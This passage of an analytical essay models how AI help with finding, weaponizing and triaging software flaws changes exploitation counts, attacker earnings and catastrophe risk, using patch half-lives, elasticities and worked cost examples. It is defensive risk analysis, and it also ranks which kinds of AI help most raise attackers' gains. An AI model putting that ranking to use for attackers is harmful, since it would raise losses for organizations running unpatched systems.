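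Exploitation records do not show how the 1% splits into the factors w and u. If attackers have exploits for 4% of flaws (w) and use a quarter of them (u), w could rise 25-fold but u only fourfold. If the public code and instructions for 26% of flaws are good enough to use, w could rise less than fourfold and u about 26-fold.

Attackers may also have too few people to exploit more flaws. Suppose half of the 2,000 weaponized flaws are in products worth attacking. The table shows how many flaws attackers would exploit, depending on how many they can handle in a year.

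| Change | Attackers can handle 500 | Attackers can handle 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 1,000 |
| Twice as many flaws disclosed | 500 | 2,000 |
| Four times the share weaponized | 500 | 4,000 |
| Both | 500 | 5,000 |

Attackers who can handle only 500 flaws gain nothing from more flaws or exploits except a wider choice.

### More disclosed flaws

Elasticity measures how strongly one quantity responds to another. It is roughly the percentage change in the first for each 1% change in the second. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, Garrity found a 45% rise in new CVEs and a 10% rise in newly exploited flaws, which gives an elasticity of

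ln 1.10 / ln 1.45 ≈ 0.26

At that elasticity, doubling the number of disclosed flaws would raise the number exploited by about 20%, compared with 100% at an elasticity of 1. The counts are small enough that, given chance variation, the true elasticity could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.6.

Other counts give higher elasticities. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports a comparison by Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence unit, based on CISA's list. *CISA KEV 2026* (KBY Technologies, 2026) counted 324 additions to that list by 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025, which implies an elasticity of 0.4 to 0.5. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's monthly averages of 10.5 exploited flaws in 2025 and 18 in the first eight months of 2026.

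| Source | Period | Disclosed flaws | Exploited flaws | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrity | Half a year, to June 2026 | +45% | +10% | 0.26 |
| Hinton | One year, to autumn 2026 | +105% | +37% | 0.44 |
| Woollacott | 2025 to January–August 2026 | about +80% | +71% | 0.9 |

The 80% in the last row comes from comparing two other sources. Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 CVEs in the first eight months of 2026, or about 7,200 a month, while VulnCheck's total for 2025 works out to about 4,000 a month.

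Most of the increase in Google's count came from N-days. Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11, so N-days must have risen from about 2.5 a month to seven. Google's yearly totals imply a smaller rise in N-days, but still more than a doubling. N-day exploitation therefore grew faster than disclosures, as it would if weaponization had improved. A change in the mix of flaws could also explain this, because disclosures of high-risk flaws grew faster than disclosures overall, from 131 a month in January to 350 in August.

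These elasticities may be too low because attackers take time to reach new flaws. In the earlier example of disclosures doubling to 100,000, the elasticity is 0.58 in the first year but 1 in the long run. More organizations now assign CVE numbers, which also inflates the disclosure count. Zero Day Clock gives this as a major reason never to divide one count by the other.

Other problems make the figures too high. More organizations now report exploitation, and exploit-building tools improved over the same months, so exploitation might have risen even without the extra disclosures.

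Most newly disclosed flaws have little immediate effect. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports that before June Microsoft published about 100 advisories a month, and that in October it published 1,415. Attackers were known to have exploited only one of the October flaws when Microsoft released the fixes. But a defender's discovery can help attackers within days. Greig describes a flaw in BeyondTrust's software that an AI research agent, Hacktron AI, found on its own. Google saw one group exploiting it within four days of disclosure and five more within a week.

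D may not keep rising. Talos expects disclosures to level off once AI has worked through existing code.

### A separate term for secret flaws

D leaves out flaws that attackers find and keep secret. No fix exists for these, so every system running the product stays open. Including them gives

L = D × w × u × S × ℓ + Z × u<sub>z</sub> × S<sub>0</sub> × ℓ

Z is the number of secret flaws for which attackers have exploits, u<sub>z</sub> is the share they use, and S<sub>0</sub> is the number of systems running the product. When defenders find and publish one of these flaws, it moves from the second term to the first. AI that helps defenders search therefore raises D and lowers Z, while AI that helps attackers search raises Z. The elasticities above do not measure the effect of helping attackers search, because they start from disclosed flaws.

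The AI-built zero-day exploit that Google reported in May belongs in the second term. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it bypassed two-factor login in a popular open-source administration tool. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but mistakes in their code probably interfered. Google has high confidence that AI helped find the flaw and build the exploit.

Secret flaws are more common in serious attacks. VulnCheck found that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws used by ransomware groups first came to light through zero-day attacks. Among all newly exploited flaws, about half that share had evidence of exploitation by the day they were published.

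In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier expects AI to remove the easy flaws first, which would make the remaining secret ones more valuable. Attackers could use those sparingly to avoid detection, or against many victims at once before a fix arrives. If more of them attacked many victims at once, losses could rise even while Z fell.

### Faster exploits

If half of the remaining unpatched systems install the fix every h days, the number still open t days after its release is

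S(t) = S<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>−t/h</sup>

WannaCry struck 59 days after the fix. If the share of unpatched systems has a half-life of 30 days, 98% are still unpatched on day 1 and 26% on day 59, so an exploit on day 1 could reach about 3.8 times as many (2<sup>58/30</sup>). With a half-life of seven days, the shares are 91% and 0.3%, and the earlier exploit could reach about 310 times as many.

The second figure depends on almost everyone installing the fix eventually. The table shows the advantage of day 1 over day 59 when some systems never get the fix.

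| Systems that never get the fix | 30-day half-life for the rest | 7-day half-life for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 times | 310 times |
| 1% | 3.7 times | 70 times |
| 20% | 2.4 times | 4.6 times |
| All | No advantage | No advantage |

Xiao and colleagues name industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances as examples of systems that are slow or hard to patch. Developing exploits faster helps attackers little against the ones that are never patched, because slower attackers can still exploit them.

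Attackers who were already quick also gain less. The public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw, took about two weeks. Having it on day 1 instead of day 14 would give attackers 1.4 times as many open systems if the half-life is 30 days, and 3.6 times as many if it is seven days. Cutting the time from one day to one minute adds at most 10% in either case. A model that builds an exploit within a day therefore already gives attackers most of the benefit of speed.

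The formula assumes that users can install the fix as soon as it becomes public, but often they can't. For the Firefox flaws that Xiao and colleagues tested, the corrected source code was public for a median of 19 days before the release that contained it. Microsoft's Autopatch service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of the devices in a fleet. Even careful users are as exposed as they would be to a zero-day until the update reaches them.

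BlueKeep shows that speed can make little difference. The counts of exposed systems soon after the fix and in November 2019 imply that the number took over a year to halve, if the scans are comparable. An exploit 58 days earlier would have found only about 10% more systems exposed. Attackers needed a more reliable exploit, and working faster would not by itself have produced one.

Speed doesn't help a group that used a flaw before the fix came out, but it can still help groups that use the flaw later, as in the ToolShell attacks.

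### Cheaper exploits

The cost of an exploit determines which flaws are worth exploiting, however long the work takes. Suppose that in one year 10 flaws could each earn attackers $1 million, 100 could each earn $100,000 and 1,000 could each earn $10,000. If an exploit costs $50,000, only the 110 most valuable flaws are worth exploiting, and attackers earn $20 million before costs. If it costs $2,000, the average for a Windows exploit in Anthropic's test, all 1,110 are worth exploiting, and attackers earn $30 million before costs.

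The number of exploited flaws grows tenfold while attackers' earnings grow by only half, because the flaws that had been too expensive to exploit were the least valuable. If victims' losses are proportional to those earnings, a forecast based on the number of exploited flaws would greatly overstate the harm.

The result changes if attackers are short of skilled people rather than money. With enough specialists for only 20 exploits, they would choose all ten flaws in the best group and ten from the next, and earn $11 million. Removing the shortage would raise their earnings to $30 million, nearly three times as much.

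### Better choices by attackers and defenders

In the same example, attackers with time for 20 exploits might notice only half of the flaws in each group. They would exploit five of the best flaws and 15 from the next group, earning $6.5 million. Noticing every flaw would raise that to $11 million. But if attackers could exploit all 1,110 flaws, choosing between them would not increase their earnings.

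The choice of victims can matter more. Suppose that 20 of 2,000 open systems belong to organizations that would each lose $1 million, and the rest to organizations that would each lose $10,000. An attacker who breaks into 100 systems at random causes about $2 million in losses on average, while one who starts with the 20 most valuable causes $20.8 million. AI agents that could attack all 2,000 would cause $39.8 million without having to choose, so choosing well matters most to attackers who can handle only a few victims.

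Defenders can limit losses by installing the most important fixes first. If each exploited flaw caused the same loss and defenders fixed in time every flaw that EPSS v4 flagged, the share of losses they avoided would equal the share of exploited flaws that EPSS v4 flagged. That share was about 75% in Empirical Security's test and 40% for 2025 flaws in the harder Milan test.

Quick exploits make that harder. Shortening the half-life from 30 days to seven cuts the number of systems open on day 59 by almost 99%, but the number open on day 1 by only 7%. Faster sorting would therefore help very little against a worm released on the first day, but a great deal against attacks spread over months, because the total time that systems spend open falls by about three quarters.

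Recorded Future's *AI Hype vs. Reality* argues that the number of new flaws matters less than whether defenders can check and rank them fast enough to act. This argument applies to attacks on disclosed flaws, but ranking CVEs does not protect against flaws that are still secret.

### When the ranking changes

The table compares the different kinds of help using the same 1,110 flaws. At the start, attackers notice half of the flaws in each group and have time for 20 exploits. In the first column, attackers can exploit only one in five of the flaws worth $1 million, because these are in well-protected products. In the second column, they have the skill to exploit every flaw. In the third, they also have enough labour to try all 1,110, so they no longer need to notice which are best.

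| Change | Best flaws hard to exploit | Every flaw easy to exploit | Labour also unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.9 million | $6.5 million | $30 million |
| Twice as many flaws disclosed | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| Skill to exploit every flaw | 2.2 times | No change | No change |
| Time for 40 exploits instead of 20 | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | No change |
| Every good flaw noticed | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | No change |

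AI help with weaponization can provide both the skill and the extra time, which together multiply earnings by 2.9 in the first column but only by 1.3 in the second. This kind of help therefore raises earnings the most when the best flaws are hard to exploit. Once attackers can exploit every flaw they want to, only a larger supply of flaws helps them.

Triage can also be the most valuable kind of help. If attackers in the second column noticed only a tenth of the flaws, noticing all of them would raise their earnings about fivefold, while doubling disclosures would raise them less than twofold. But attackers already concentrate on popular products, and anyone can use EPSS, so they probably miss far fewer than nine in ten good opportunities.

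With 20 exploits a year, attackers in the second column earn 1.7 times as much when disclosures double, although they exploit the same number of flaws. Losses can therefore increase a lot even if the number of exploited flaws rises little with disclosures.

### The rare flaws behind catastrophes

Very few flaws cause catastrophic losses. Of the three flaw-related catastrophes in the past 16 years, WannaCry and NotPetya used a flaw that already had a fix, while MOVEit involved a secret one. That gives starting rates of 0.125 catastrophes a year for known flaws and about 0.06 for secret ones. The table shows how different kinds of AI help would change those rates.

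| Change | Known flaws, per year | Secret flaws, per year | Total compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0.06 | – |
| Attackers can exploit three times as many severe known flaws | 0.375 | 0.06 | 2.3 times |
| Attackers and defenders both find 12% of flaws instead of 6% | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.4 times |
| Attackers find 50% instead of 5%, defenders stay at 5% | 0.125 | 0.63 | 4.0 times |
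| Defenders find 50% instead of 5%, attackers stay at 5% | 0.23 | 0.03 | 1.4 times |
| Attackers use a quarter more of their opportunities | 0.16 | 0.08 | 1.25 times |

The threefold rise in the second row is a guess. It would be right if attackers could previously exploit about 13% of severe known flaws and can now exploit 39%, roughly the share of recent browser and Windows flaws that the best models exploited. For the case where defenders find more flaws, the table applies the elasticity of 0.26 to the known ones, although nobody has measured it for severe flaws alone. The rates are also based on only three events, two of which used the same exploit.

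On these assumptions, weaponization raises the risk most unless attackers get far ahead of defenders in finding flaws. The number of flaws known only to attackers would have to grow fivefold to raise the risk as much as the threefold rise in exploitable known flaws. The number of zero-days Google detected rose only from eight a month to 11, though its count misses any that stayed secret.

Better searching by defenders raises the total in the table because each flaw they publish gives attackers a chance to exploit it before users install the fix. Better searching would lower the total instead if the elasticity were below about 0.09. The increase should be temporary, since published flaws stop being useful to attackers as users install the fixes.

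Triage probably has the smallest effect on catastrophes that start from a known flaw, because flaws like BlueKeep get so much attention that attackers are unlikely to overlook them. Triage may matter more in attacks like MOVEit, which depended on choosing the right product.

Speed matters more for catastrophes than for average losses, because a catastrophe requires many systems to be open at the same time. If a worm needs 300,000 open systems to cause a catastrophic loss and a flaw starts with a million, attackers have 52 days to act when the number of open systems has a 30-day half-life, but only 12 when the half-life is seven days. A somewhat later exploit could still do damage, but not cause a catastrophe.

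### Whether past rates will hold

All these calculations start from past rates of exploitation. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, argues that those rates were low mainly because attackers lacked time. About 4,000 flaws received a critical severity rating in 2025, while CISA added around 240 to its list of exploited flaws, a 17-fold difference. Chauvin expects AI to eliminate the gap between the flaws attackers could exploit and those they do exploit.

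*Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* makes a similar argument about skill. Top researchers concentrate on prestigious targets such as browsers, so much of the less prestigious software has had little expert scrutiny, and AI makes that kind of scrutiny easy to get.

In *The AI Vulnerability Surge That Doesn't Change a Thing*, Grossman (2026) takes the opposite view. He argues that attackers have never been short of flaws or exploits, that they choose the few that pay, and that they have no reason to change while their current methods work. His company, Root Evidence, aims to help eliminate the small share of flaws that attackers use, so this view supports its business.

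The 17-fold difference is a rough measure of unused opportunities. CISA's list includes older and less severe flaws. Using VulnCheck's longer list, which gained 884 flaws in 2025, would reduce the difference to 4.5-fold. Chauvin also assumes that critical flaws are good ones to exploit, although severity scores predict exploitation poorly.

The argument holds even if a lack of time explains only a small part of the gap. If a tenth of the roughly 3,760 unexploited critical flaws were left alone for that reason, removing the shortage would add about 376 exploited flaws and raise the total to 2.6 times its original level. Losses would probably rise by less, because attackers tend to use the most valuable flaws first.

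Grossman suggests that one reason for the low exploitation rate may be that there are not enough attackers to use everything already exposed. AI agents could change that even if every attacker already has plenty of exploits.

The record supports each side on different points. Attackers have left about 97% of the flaws with public code unexploited, and many of the autumn attackers used their new AI agents on old weaknesses instead of difficult exploits. That fits Grossman's view that most attackers don't lack exploits. But the number of attacks rose once cheap agents became available, which suggests that the labour for intrusions had been scarce. Chauvin makes this point too, and expects AI intrusions to threaten low- and medium-value targets in particular.

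For hard-to-exploit flaws in widely used products, WannaCry and BlueKeep are better evidence than the overall exploitation rate. In both cases attackers lacked a reliable exploit at first, although with BlueKeep they may also have lacked a motive to build a worm. Past rates are therefore a better guide to simple flaws, which attackers could already have exploited if they wanted to, than to the hard-to-exploit ones that could cause a catastrophe.

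A lack of motive also offers less protection as more groups become capable. Suppose each group with a suitable exploit has a 1% chance a year of using it recklessly, independently of the others. With five such groups, the chance that at least one uses its exploit recklessly is about 5% a year, and with 100 it is 63%. EternalBlue, for example, led to no known catastrophe until the Shadow Brokers leaked it.
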